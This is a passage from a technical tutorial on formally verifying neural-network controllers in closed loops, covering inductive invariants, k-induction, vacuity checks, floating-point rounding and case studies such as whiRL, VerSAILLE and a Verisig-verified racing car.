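The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, when the competition used the same problems, but JuliaReach has become faster. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40.

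Marzari and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that multi-step checks have no standardised benchmarks. These shared problems qualify that finding, because common problems and hardware do exist for neural-network control in general. But the survey is about reinforcement learning, and the competition report mentions that kind of training for only two of the 12 problems. Entrants also have to read each claim from a plain text file, because there is no standard format like the one for one-step checks. Sasaki and colleagues recommend creating a standard format.

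The competition's claims are also limited to whether the loop reaches or avoids certain states within a time limit, and none is a general LTL formula. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express as current challenges in verifying neural networks.

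## Proving a property for all time

A bounded search looks for a boost only up to a chosen step, such as step 100 or step 1,000. To prove G ¬boost, we have to rule out a boost at every step. We can do this by mathematical induction, showing that the claim holds at the start and that, if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. We only have to examine a single step of the loop, so the proof takes the same amount of work however long the controller runs.

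### Inductive invariants

The proof needs a set of states, which we can call Inv. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, list three conditions that together prove G p:

1. Every initial state is in Inv.
2. Every step from a state in Inv leads to a state in Inv.
3. p is true of every state in Inv.

By condition 1, every run starts in Inv, and by condition 2, no step leaves it, so every reachable state is in Inv. By condition 3, p is then true of every reachable state, which is what G p means. A set that meets the first two conditions is called an inductive invariant.

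Condition 2 is usually the hardest to check because it covers every state in Inv, including states that no run reaches. A claim can therefore be true of every run and still fail the condition. For example, "level at most 8" is true of every run of the tank, but it fails because it allows level 8, where the network boosts and the next level is 10 or 11. A solver would return the step from 8 to 10 as an apparent violation, even though no run reaches 8.

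A smaller set solves the problem. Take the levels from 0 to 7:

- At levels 0 to 5 the network pumps, so the next level is at most 7.
- At levels 6 and 7 it idles, so the level doesn't rise.

No step leaves this set, and it contains the initial level, 4. All its levels are at most 8, so G (x ≤ 8) holds. The network doesn't boost at any of them, so G ¬boost holds too. "At most 7" is easier to prove than "at most 8", even though it is a stronger claim, because the induction step starts from a stronger assumption about the present level. "Never boosts" needs no strengthening, since the levels where the network doesn't boost are exactly 0 to 7.

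For a small system, a program can find this set by starting with all the states that satisfy the claim and repeatedly deleting any state from which a step can leave the set. Here it deletes 8 and then stops, because there is nothing more to delete. If it had to delete the initial level, the claim would be false.

The argument also works for infinitely many states, where a search that visited them one by one would never finish. Suppose the level could be any real number and demand could be anything between 0 and 1. The network would pump when the level is below 5.5, idle from 5.5 to 7.5 and boost above 7.5. Pumping from below 5.5 leaves the level below 7.5, and idling never raises it, so "at most 7.5" is an inductive invariant.

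### Induction over several steps

Instead of strengthening the claim, we can look at more than one step at a time. This method, k-induction, also proves G p from two conditions:

- Base case: p is true of the first k states of every run.
- Inductive step: whenever p is true of k states in a row, it is true of the next state. The k states can begin anywhere, not only at an initial state.

If both conditions hold, p is true of every state in every run. Otherwise, some run would have a first state that violates p. By the base case, at least k states would come before it, and p would be true of all of them. By the inductive step, p would then be true of the violating state too, which is a contradiction. With k = 1, the method is ordinary induction. A bounded search can check the base case.

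For the tank and the claim x ≤ 8, k = 1 fails because the level can go from 8 to 10. With k = 2, the base case holds because the level is 4 and then 5 or 6. The inductive step could fail only if two levels in a row were at most 8 and the next was higher. The second level would then have to be 8, the only level within the limit from which the tank can exceed it. But no level leads to 8, because levels up to 7 lead to at most 7 and levels of 8 or more lead to at least 10. So k = 2 proves the claim.

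k-induction cannot prove some true claims, however large k is. Suppose the network idled at level 12 instead of boosting. Without demand, the level could stay at 12 for any number of steps and then fall to 11, where the network boosts. So for every k there would be a sequence of k states without a boost followed by a boost, even though a tank that starts at level 4 never gets near level 12. We can exclude such sequences by requiring all the states to be different, since a shortest run to a violation never repeats a state. With this requirement, k-induction proves "never boosts" in the changed tank with k = 2. The set of levels 0 to 7 would also prove it, without any change.

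### k-induction on internet controllers

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to neural networks that manage internet traffic and computing jobs. Their first tool, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking. It found violations but could prove claims only under strong assumptions, such as runs of very few steps. For each k, its successor, whiRL 2.0, first uses bounded model checking to search for a violation within k steps and then tries k-induction. If neither gives an answer, it increases k by one.

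Like a bounded search, k-induction needs a copy of the network for every step. Amir and colleagues reduce the computation by using the overlap between consecutive inputs. Their traffic controller, Aurora, receives statistics on its last ten decisions, and nine of those ten appear again in the next input, so the solver doesn't have to treat the inputs as independent.

They checked three controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next piece of a video, and DeepRM selects which waiting job to start on a computing cluster. The results below include those from whiRL 1.0, which had already found the violations.

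| System | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises its rate | proved with k = 2 in a few seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers its rate | proved with k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it never lowers its rate | violated |
| Pensieve | After fast downloads, it raises the resolution before the video ends | violated |
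| Pensieve | After slow downloads, it lowers the resolution before the video ends | proved with k = 1 in about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With all resources free and small jobs waiting, it never prefers to wait | proved |
| DeepRM | With no resources free, it prefers to wait | violated |

The two Aurora proofs concern liveness properties, which need a different query. The solver looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which Aurora never raises its rate. If there are none, every stretch of k steps contains a raise, so Aurora keeps raising its rate for as long as the run lasts, though not necessarily at every step. The proof also sets a deadline for the next raise. In excellent conditions, Aurora may lower its rate at one step, as the violation in the table shows, but must raise it at the next.

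The formal definitions limit what these proofs cover. "Poor conditions" means that Aurora sends data at least twice as fast as it arrives, while delays remain steady and close to their minimum. This describes a connection that drops excess data at once, so the proof doesn't apply to connections that queue the data, which have long delays. The Pensieve proof covers only cases where all eight recent downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds for each 4-second piece of video. It also shows only that the highest resolution isn't Pensieve's first choice, which is weaker than the claim that Pensieve lowers the resolution.

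Amir and colleagues proved a more general result for DeepRM by letting the resource inputs take any value. Whenever the queue contains identical jobs, the network gives starting job 2 a higher probability than waiting. With such a queue, waiting is never DeepRM's most probable action, even when the cluster is full and waiting is the only sensible choice, so the known violations were not rare cases.

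They also used binary search to find numerical limits. One search finds how far Aurora can lower its rate in excellent conditions. The solver checks each proposed limit until the remaining interval is small enough. Another search finds how far the sending rate must exceed the arrival rate before Aurora always lowers it. They ran these searches on several Aurora networks that had earned similar rewards in training and found that the networks followed different rules outside it. Some responded to the ratio of the highest to the lowest recent values, and others to the values themselves.

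Amir and colleagues call these limits invariants, although each comes from one-step checks of the network. These checks are enough for Aurora because its model lets a run start in any state, so a condition holds throughout every run only if it holds in every state. They would fail for the tank, whose network boosts at level 8. Zhou and Tripakis also point out that this shortcut depends on special features of communication systems.

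### Why no program can settle every claim

A tool that keeps increasing k may never give an answer, and the undecidability theorem of Hosseini and colleagues means that no algorithm can avoid this for every loop. The proof has three parts:

1. Earlier work showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.
2. The plant in the proof does no work of its own. It returns each action to the network as the next observation.
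3. By an earlier theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether its output a₁ ever exceeds a given number c between 0 and 1. This is the LTL claim F (a₁ > c), so no algorithm can decide every LTL claim.

The proof uses an "eventually" claim, but the result also applies to bounds. The loop is deterministic, so each starting state has only one run, and on that run F (a₁ > c) is false exactly when G (a₁ ≤ c) is true. An algorithm that decided every claim of the form "this value stays at or below c" would therefore decide the "eventually" claims too.

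Hosseini and colleagues also found an error in an earlier proof of a similar theorem for networks without memory. That proof claims to use ReLUs to build a function with a jump, but ReLUs are continuous, and no finite combination of them by addition, multiplication or composition can produce a jump. The error invalidates the proof, but the theorem could still be true.

Undecidability means that no single method works for every loop, but a particular loop can still have a proof, as the tank does. Undecidability here depends on numbers having unlimited precision. A model that stores every value in a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any claim about it, but there are usually far too many states to visit.

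### Growing and shrinking a set of states

To find an inductive invariant automatically, Hosseini and colleagues run two searches side by side up to a fixed depth.

The minimal search starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, much like the breadth-first search for finite models. If a step adds nothing new, the set is an inductive invariant, and it is the smallest one because it contains only reachable states. For the tank, the search stops at {4, 5, 6, 7}.

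The maximal search starts with the set of all states and, in each round, replaces it with the set of states reachable from it in one step. After t rounds, the set contains every state that a run could be in at step t or later. If the claim is true of every state in the set, only the steps before t remain to be checked, and the minimal search has already visited the states reachable in those steps.

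Each search can prove bounds that the other cannot. The maximal search never proves x ≤ 8 for the tank, because levels above 8 lead to still higher ones and so never leave the set. In the earlier example, a tank's level halves its distance to 6 at every step. If that level is limited to between 0 and 8 and starts at 4, the minimal search never ends, but the maximal search proves "at most 7" after one round, because levels from 0 to 8 lead to levels from 3 to 7.

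The algorithm as printed starts counting at step 1, like the bounded formulas in the same paper, so a user should check the initial states separately.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the searches on cart-pole, with a depth limit of 9 and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The property requires the pole's angle to stay within a limit and the cart to stay within one unit of the centre forever. As printed, the formula limits the angle in only one direction, which is probably a mistake. They tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees on three recurrent policies, with the pole initially upright and the cart at the centre.

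| Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | violated at all four limits, each in under 3 seconds |
| One layer of 32 units | minimal invariant found for 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds; 7,571 seconds for 9 degrees; no answer for 6 and 18 degrees |
| Two layers of 16 units | proved at all four limits, each in under 12 seconds |

The 4.5-degree result in the same row answers the two unanswered cases, because a pole that always stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6, 9 and 18. The timeouts are also hard to explain. The minimal search builds the same set whatever the limit is, so if the set stopped growing at depth 3 for 4.5 degrees, it should have done so for every limit. Either the program differs from the published algorithm or the table contains an error.

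The results for the other two policies show that a policy's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Proving the property for the two-layer policy was as easy as refuting it for the smallest one. All the results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant.

### Splitting the check between network and plant

For larger networks, even checking a given invariant can be too slow. The condition on steps involves the network and the plant at once. General solvers struggle with the network, while specialised network verifiers can't express many plants, for example one with random disturbances. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the condition in two with an intermediate statement, which they call a bridge:

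- If the state is in Inv and the network chooses the action, the bridge is true.
- If the bridge is true and the plant takes a step, the next state is in Inv.

A network verifier handles the first part and a general solver the second. Together they imply the original condition.

The bridge has to link states with actions. For the tank at levels 0 to 7, "the network pumps or idles" is true but too weak, because it allows pumping at level 7, which could raise the level to 9. A bridge that works is "the level is 0 to 5 and the network pumps, or the level is 6 or 7 and the network idles".

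Their program constructs the bridge automatically:

1. It starts with the whole of Inv as one region.
2. The network verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs in that region.
3. The solver checks whether every step with such outputs stays in Inv. If so, the region and its bounds become part of the bridge.
4. If every such step leaves Inv, the set isn't inductive, and the program stops.
5. Otherwise, the program cuts the region in half along each dimension and repeats steps 2 to 4 on the parts.

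In the tank example, the program would first split the levels 0 to 7 into 0 to 3 and 4 to 7. The network always pumps on the first part, and the level stays below 7. On the second part it may pump or idle, so the program splits that part again, into 4 to 5 and 6 to 7, and both pass.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on a simulated object that a network steers in two dimensions. The object must stay inside a rectangle, and the proposed invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle. They compared the split check with a single query to the solver Z3, which they limited to one hour.

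| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Single query | Split check |
|---|---|---|
| 32 each | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 48 each | 410 s | 0.5 s |
| 56 each | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 64 each | no answer | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 each | no answer | 1.9 s |

For a second group of networks, movements could fall short by up to half. Across both groups, the split check proved the rectangle inductive for 17 of the 18 networks and showed that it wasn't inductive for the other. That network could still be safe, because a different set of states might be inductive.

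The user has to supply the candidate set, and Zhou and Tripakis leave generating it automatically to future work. The program may also split regions forever if the state space is infinite, although it always finished in these tests. The tested plant has only two state variables and moves by a tenth of the network's output, so the results are weak evidence for how the method would handle complicated plants.

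### Reusing a proof about permitted actions

Control engineers have already found safe sets for some complicated plants. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* presents VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such results to neural networks. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about programs that control continuous motion. It can be used to prove that a property holds for all time even when nobody can solve the plant's differential equations exactly.

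Such a proof usually covers a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state instead of prescribing one. In one example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only when the distance and speed meet certain conditions. The proof shows that a car whose controller obeys the envelope never hits the car ahead.

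The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Take an envelope with a proof of safety, together with the inductive invariant from that proof.
2. Use an existing tool, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a formula that is true of exactly the permitted combinations of state and action.
3. Ask a network verifier whether the network ever picks a forbidden action in a state inside the invariant.

If the envelope allows every step of the loop, the safety proof applies to the network as well. Only step 1 involves reasoning about motion over time, and what remains is a check of a single pass through the loop. After retraining the network, a user has to repeat only step 3.

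For the tank, an envelope could permit a pump up to level 5, a boost up to level 4, and idling from level 1 to level 7. If the level starts between 0 and 7, any controller that obeys the envelope keeps it there. The tank's network obeys it at all these levels, so the bound of 8 holds. But the envelope would also accept a network that boosts at level 4, so this proof establishes the limit but does not show that the network never boosts. A failed check can also be a false alarm. A network that pumped at level 6 could raise the level to 8, which is outside the envelope but within the limit.

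The conditions often involve products and squares of variables, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the conditions with linear approximations, then uses exact arithmetic to discard false counterexamples.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to vertical collision avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. In their setup, the other aircraft flies level, and a separate network handles each previous advisory.

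| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h |
| Six advisories to climb or descend | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

For the unsafe networks, the program listed every region of violating inputs, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one case, a network switched its advice from climbing to descending, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two networks found safe for level flight also had violations when the other aircraft could climb or descend. The analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict".

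In another test, they trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the check showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, discusses VerSAILLE as a particularly relevant approach to safety over unlimited time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines results from network verifiers with proofs about the plant in a proof assistant (also called an interactive theorem prover), a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It observes that tools based on reachable sets rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. It then presents a proof for all time about a continuous plant in the proof assistant Rocq, which is the first result of its kind in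 any proof assistant as far as its authors know. VerSAILLE also builds on a proof assistant, KeYmaera X, so whether this result is the first depends on how much of the proof must be done in the proof assistant.

A barrier certificate serves a similar purpose for continuous motion. It is a function of the state that is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state, and the plant's motion can never take it from at most 0 to above 0. The states where it is at most 0 form an inductive invariant. Researchers have trained neural networks to act as barrier certificates, but a trained certificate proves safety only after someone verifies it. Teuber and colleagues found that, for controllers in continuous time, such verification was limited to simple linear control functions.

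### When the network is the proof

"Neural model checking" mostly refers to using neural networks to check other systems, rather than checking the networks themselves. In *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), the system being checked is a hardware design, and a trained network serves as the proof that the design satisfies an LTL formula.

The network assigns a number to each pair of a hardware state and a state of the automaton for the negated formula. This number must never rise during a step, and it must fall whenever the run leaves an accepting state. Since it can't fall forever, no run visits accepting states infinitely often, so no run violates the formula. Giacobbe and colleagues train the network on random runs, then use a solver to check both rules for every possible step. Because the guarantee comes from the solver's check, mistakes in training can't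 produce a false proof, though they can prevent the method from finding one.

On 194 hardware problems, with time limits under five hours, this method completed an average of 11 per cent more tasks than the leading commercial tool. But it could not represent an inductive invariant, so it was limited to liveness properties.

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe et al., 2025) adds a threshold. The states for which the network returns a number at or below the threshold form the inductive invariant, and the rules for the number have to hold only in those states. For the tank, a network that returns 0 for levels up to 7 and 1 for higher levels, with a threshold of 0, would represent the invariant "at most 7".

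For pure safety claims, like the tank example, the new method only matched the best existing tools, and every tool finished 80 per cent of those tasks in under a second. For formulas that combine safety and liveness, the new method was faster than the leading model checkers on 61 per cent of tasks.

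## Interpreting a pass, a failure or an undecided result

A checker returns a pass, a counterexample or no verdict. A counterexample is the easiest to test, because it describes a run that the user can repeat. A pass may mean that the controller is safe, but a badly written formula, a wrong model or a rounding error can also produce one, so a pass needs the most care.

### Replaying a counterexample

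A counterexample from a closed-loop check contains a starting state and the environment's choice at each step, such as the demand on the tank. To replay it, the user does the following:

1. Start the simulator in the listed state, and set the controller's memory, if it has any, to the listed value.
2. At each step, run the original network and apply the action it chooses, even if the counterexample has a different one.
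3. Apply the listed demand and compare the simulator's next state with the one in the counterexample.
4. Evaluate the formula on the resulting trace.

If the trace violates the formula, the violation is real, at least in the simulator. Otherwise, the first difference between the two runs indicates the cause. If the network chose a different action in the same state, the checker was using a simplified or rounded version of the network. If the actions agree but the next states differ, the plant model doesn't match the simulator.

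The error can also be in the simulator. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modelled a highway car with a neural network controller and found that the simulator supplied for the case study was inconsistent with its written specification. After trying to repair the inconsistencies, they found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

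When the model groups states into cells, a counterexample is a path of cells that many runs may follow, so one failed replay doesn't prove it spurious. Suppose rain can make the tank's demand −1, and the checker returns the path {3, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8}, followed by a boost. A replay with demands 1 and 0 gives levels 4, 5 and 7, and fails because the network idles at 7. But demands 1 and −1 give levels 4, 5 and 8, and the network boosts at 8. A solver can determine whether a counterexample is real by searching for any starting state and demands that reproduce the whole counterexample.

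Some tools don't return a full run. A one-step solver returns a single state, as Marzari and colleagues describe, and a failed induction step gives a single transition. Neither refutes G ¬boost, because replaying the state or transition doesn't show that the loop ever reaches it.

For an "eventually" claim, the replay must also show that the lasso closes, meaning that the state at the end of the loop, including any memory, equals the state at its start. If the two states are only close, the real run may drift away from the loop and eventually satisfy the formula.

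Even a real violation may be acceptable, as most of the ACAS Xu violations were, or too improbable to matter.

### Undecided results

A tool may fail to decide because its bounds are too wide, because it runs out of time or memory, or because it crashes. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, assign "false" to all these outcomes, as they do to a counterexample. This is sensible when deciding whether to rely on a controller, but a report should still distinguish a counterexample from the other outcomes, because only a counterexample shows that the model violates the formula.

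For the tank, interval arithmetic proved x ≤ 8 for the first two steps and returned "unknown" for the third, and the user may report exactly that. Reporting "no violation found" would be misleading because this method doesn't search for violations, as would reporting "the level may exceed 8", because the tank's level never exceeds 8.

Partial results are worth reporting if their limits are clear. A bounded search that ran out of time at depth 13 may have ruled out every violation up to depth 12. A tool that splits the starting states may have proved the claim for 92 per cent of them. That doesn't mean a run has a 92 per cent chance of being safe, because the system may start in the other 8 per cent most of the time.

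Users can repeat an undecided check with smaller cells, more time or another tool. A sound proof is valid however many attempts failed before it, whereas repeating a statistical test makes a pass by chance more likely. The claim must stay the same between attempts. If the proof succeeded only after the user halved the range of starting levels, the report must give the smaller range.

### Passes that hold for the wrong reason

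The formula G (x ≥ 8 → idle) means "at level 8 or above, the controller idles". It passes in the tank even though the network boosts at level 8, because the loop only reaches levels 4 to 7 and the condition never arises. G (x ≥ 8 → boost) passes for the same reason.

Logicians call such a pass vacuous. An older name, "antecedent failure", comes from a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). In 2001, Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) extended the idea to any part of a formula. Under this definition, a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything else without changing the verdict.

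A user can't try every replacement for a part of the formula, but if the part occurs only once, trying the most demanding replacement is enough. That replacement is "false" if making the part true helps the formula pass, and "true" if making the part true makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the new formula still passes, the part made no difference.

| Formula that passes | Replacement | New formula | Result |
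|---|---|---|---|
| G (x ≥ 8 → idle) | "idle" becomes false | G (x < 8) | passes, so "idle" made no difference |
| G (x ≥ 6 → idle) | "idle" becomes false | G (x < 6) | fails on the run 4, 6 |
| G (x ≥ 5 → ¬boost) | "x ≥ 5" becomes true | G ¬boost | passes, so the condition made no difference |

The failure in the second row is a good result because the run 4, 6 gives an example in which the condition arises and the network idles, as the formula requires. Kupferman and Vardi point out that most checkers return a counterexample with a failure but no example like this one with a pass.

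The pass in the third row is vacuous but harmless, because the controller satisfies a stronger claim than the one the user wrote. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, note that users of model checkers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that vacuity is slow to detect under some definitions. For a rule of the form "if p, then never a", checking G ¬p is a quick test for the most misleading case. If G ¬p passes, p never arises.

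*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. Users can check the extra formulas by hand if their tool lacks this step.

A missing pair of brackets can make a rule vacuous. Manganaris and colleagues give an example of a robot that must never be in a conference room while the room is busy. They print the rule as G busy → ¬conference. By the usual convention, G applies only to "busy", so the condition becomes "the room is busy at every step from now on". If the room is ever free, the rule holds whatever the robot does. The intended formula is G (busy → ¬conference).

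A contradictory model makes every formula pass. If a modeller requires both x₀ = 4 and x₀ ≥ 5, no run meets both conditions, so the solver finds no violation of any formula. Checking a formula that ought to fail will expose the mistake. The tank pumps at level 4, so if G ¬pump ("it never pumps") passes, the model has no runs.

### A pump slightly stronger than the model

The proof for real-valued levels and demands relied on the pump adding exactly 2 units. Pumping from below 5.5 therefore never raised the level above 7.5, where the network boosts.

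Suppose the real pump adds 2.1 units, an error of 5 per cent. The following run is then possible:

| Level | Action | Demand | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | pump | 0 | 6.1 |
| 6.1 | idle | 0.65 | 5.45 |
| 5.45 | pump | 0 | 7.55 |
| 7.55 | boost | 0 to 1 | 9.55 to 10.55 |

The run violates both G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8). The proof contains no error, but it is about a different pump. Any gain above 2 allows a boost, because demand can bring the level to just below 5.5 and the next pump action then lifts it above 7.5. The pass did not show that the claim had no margin.

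The solution is to include the uncertainty in the model. If each pump can add anything from 1.9 to 2.1 units, the check fails and can return the run above before anyone installs the pump. A network that stopped pumping at 5.3 instead of 5.5 would pass for every gain up to 2.2. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes such uncertainty in its definition of a control loop, as a set of admissible perturbations. Prebet and colleagues prove that their highway car avoids collisions on trips of any length while the reaction time and braking force vary, but their proof covers only a single lane with cars ahead or behind.

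Margins make proofs harder. Ruchkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering more real behaviour and keeping the model verifiable. They started with simple models they could verify, then extended them step by step. The ranges must also come from measurements, and a margin for the pump's gain does not cover a leak that was left out of the model.

### Rounding

Most neural-network verifiers model calculations with real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round their results. When two actions have nearly equal scores, the verifier's model and the running controller can therefore select different actions.

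Suppose the pump adds 2.1 units but demand is always 0 or 1. The level can then reach exactly 7.5 after 12 steps but never exceeds it. At 7.5 the scores for boost and idle are both 0.5, and the network idles only because of its tie rule. A check in exact arithmetic proves G ¬boost, but the network will boost if rounding pushes the boost score even slightly above 0.5.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate real verdicts. They used the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on two image classifiers. For each image, the verifier had claimed that no change up to a given size would alter the classification. They then tried to break these claims:

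1. They dimmed the image until the verifier only just called it safe. Dimming it by another ten-millionth of its original brightness would have changed the verdict.
2. They asked the verifier for the most dangerous permitted change to the dimmed image.
3. They added tiny random changes, at most 2 ten-millionths per pixel, until the deployed network misclassified it.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images on each of five implementations of the same network operation in PyTorch. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, which uses the fast Winograd algorithm, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

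Jia and Rinard looked for borderline images, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary proofs fail. But a control loop can reach a borderline state without an attacker, as the tank does at 7.5.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't remove the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that the deployed network's output depends on the order of its additions. In double precision with results rounded down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. On parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so the same input can produce different outputs. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but misbehave under a particular order or precision, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Such behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone checking a network from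 an untrusted supplier has to consider that it may have been built in.

There are several ways to account for rounding:

- **Allow for the error.** In the original tank, the best score at each of the levels 4 to 7 is at least 0.5 above the next, so errors below 0.25 in every score can't change the action. This works only if someone has proved a limit on the error. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a claim for changes up to 0.1 and then simply asserting it for 0.09999.
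- **Round bounds outwards.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues show that such bounds can still miss the deployed output if the hardware adds numbers in another order.
- **Use coarser numbers.** If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact value. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding errors.
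- **Verify the program itself.** A software verifier can check the code that runs the network, including its rounding.

Verifying a neural network's floating-point code is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones but ran out of time or memory on the other 750, and PeSCo reported 34 passes, of which 10 were wrong.

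Explicit rounding can also be slow. *TorchLean* (2026) defines the rounding rules for single-precision numbers in the proof assistant Lean. One step in its work on a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with these rules.

### Controllers that do nothing

G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8) don't require the controller to do anything, so a controller that always idles satisfies both and lets the tank run dry. The vacuity test doesn't detect this, because nothing is wrong with the formulas.

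The user therefore needs a second claim about the task. For the tank, G (x ≥ 4) is enough. The trained network satisfies it because its levels stay between 4 and 7. The idle controller fails it at the first demand, when the level drops to 3. G F pump, "the controller pumps infinitely often", would be a poor choice because the trained network fails it too. Without demand, the network's run is 4, 6, 6, 6 and so on, and it never pumps again.

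The robot formula from Manganaris and colleagues includes such claims. Besides the rule about the conference room, it requires the robot to visit two offices infinitely often and the break room at least once. A robot that never moves therefore fails the formula, even though it obeys the conference room rule.

### Retraining

A proof about a network applies only to the exact weights that were checked. Further training, pruning (removing connections) or storing the weights with fewer digits produces a different network, and a single changed action can make a "never" claim false. A controller that keeps learning during use has no fixed weights for a proof to cover.

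Parts of the old proof can still save work. If the tank's network changes, the levels 0 to 7 are still a good candidate for an inductive invariant, so the user can start by checking the new network's actions at those eight levels.

### A verified car that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared verification results with the real behaviour of a small racing car that drives along hallways with right-angled turns. A neural network steers the car using distances from a laser scanner. The throttle is constant, so the car can't pass the check by standing still.

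Ivanov and colleagues used the tool Verisig to check whether the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run that starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range. In that time, the car takes one turn and gets about halfway along the next hallway. Verisig had to split the starting range into pieces at most 0.5 centimetres wide.

Of the 12 trained controllers that use 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays, Verisig verified seven, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. Checking each piece of the starting range took between one and two and a half hours on average. Only about a tenth of that time went to the network, and the rest went to the plant, especially the model of the scanner, because a ray may hit different walls depending on where the car is.

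Retraining a controller with the same network size and training algorithm could change the verdict. Three controllers were trained for each combination of size and algorithm, and in one combination two passed and the third timed out.

A thirteenth controller, with 41 rays, shows how to report an incomplete proof. Ivanov and colleagues list it as the largest setup the tool can handle, but they add in a caption that the tool did not finish two of the 100 pieces of the starting range within 24 hours. The proof therefore covers 98 per cent of that range.

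The model assumes that each ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. In the real hallway, shiny surfaces reflected some rays, and the scanner then registered no wall in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues drove each of the 12 controllers ten times with most of these surfaces covered, and ten times in the unmodified hallway. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 metres away. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

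| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway and another crashed in eight, while two of the unverified controllers crashed in only two runs each.

When the surfaces were covered, verified controllers were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the others in 90 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in these conditions, but their data don't support this as a comparison between controllers. The similar results aren't surprising, because "not verified" meant that the tool timed out or crashed, not that it found a violation. The training algorithm was a better guide to safety. In the unmodified hallway, controllers trained with TD3 were safe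 in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG.

The failures were predictable once the model included the fault. In simulations with five rays missing near the turn, the verified controller that had crashed every time was safe in 24 per cent of runs, and two TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 per cent. But Ivanov and colleagues couldn't train a controller that handled missing rays, so including the fault in the model would only have changed a misleading pass to a failure.

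### Monitoring the assumptions

If a model can't cover every condition, a monitor can watch for conditions the model leaves out while the system runs. The monitors described in the section on formulas look for violations of the formula, whereas a monitor for the model's assumptions can raise an alarm before anything forbidden has happened.

In the tank model with a gain of 2, a pump raises the level by between 1 and 2 units, depending on demand. Any larger rise shows that the model is wrong. With a gain of 2.1, the run 4, 6.1, 5.45, 7.55 triggers the alarm at the first step, before there is any danger. But the run 4, 5.49, 7.59 first rises by 1.49, which looks normal, so the alarm comes only at 7.59, when the network is about to boost. The monitor must therefore be able to override the next action. Idling would be a safe replacement, since it never raises the level.

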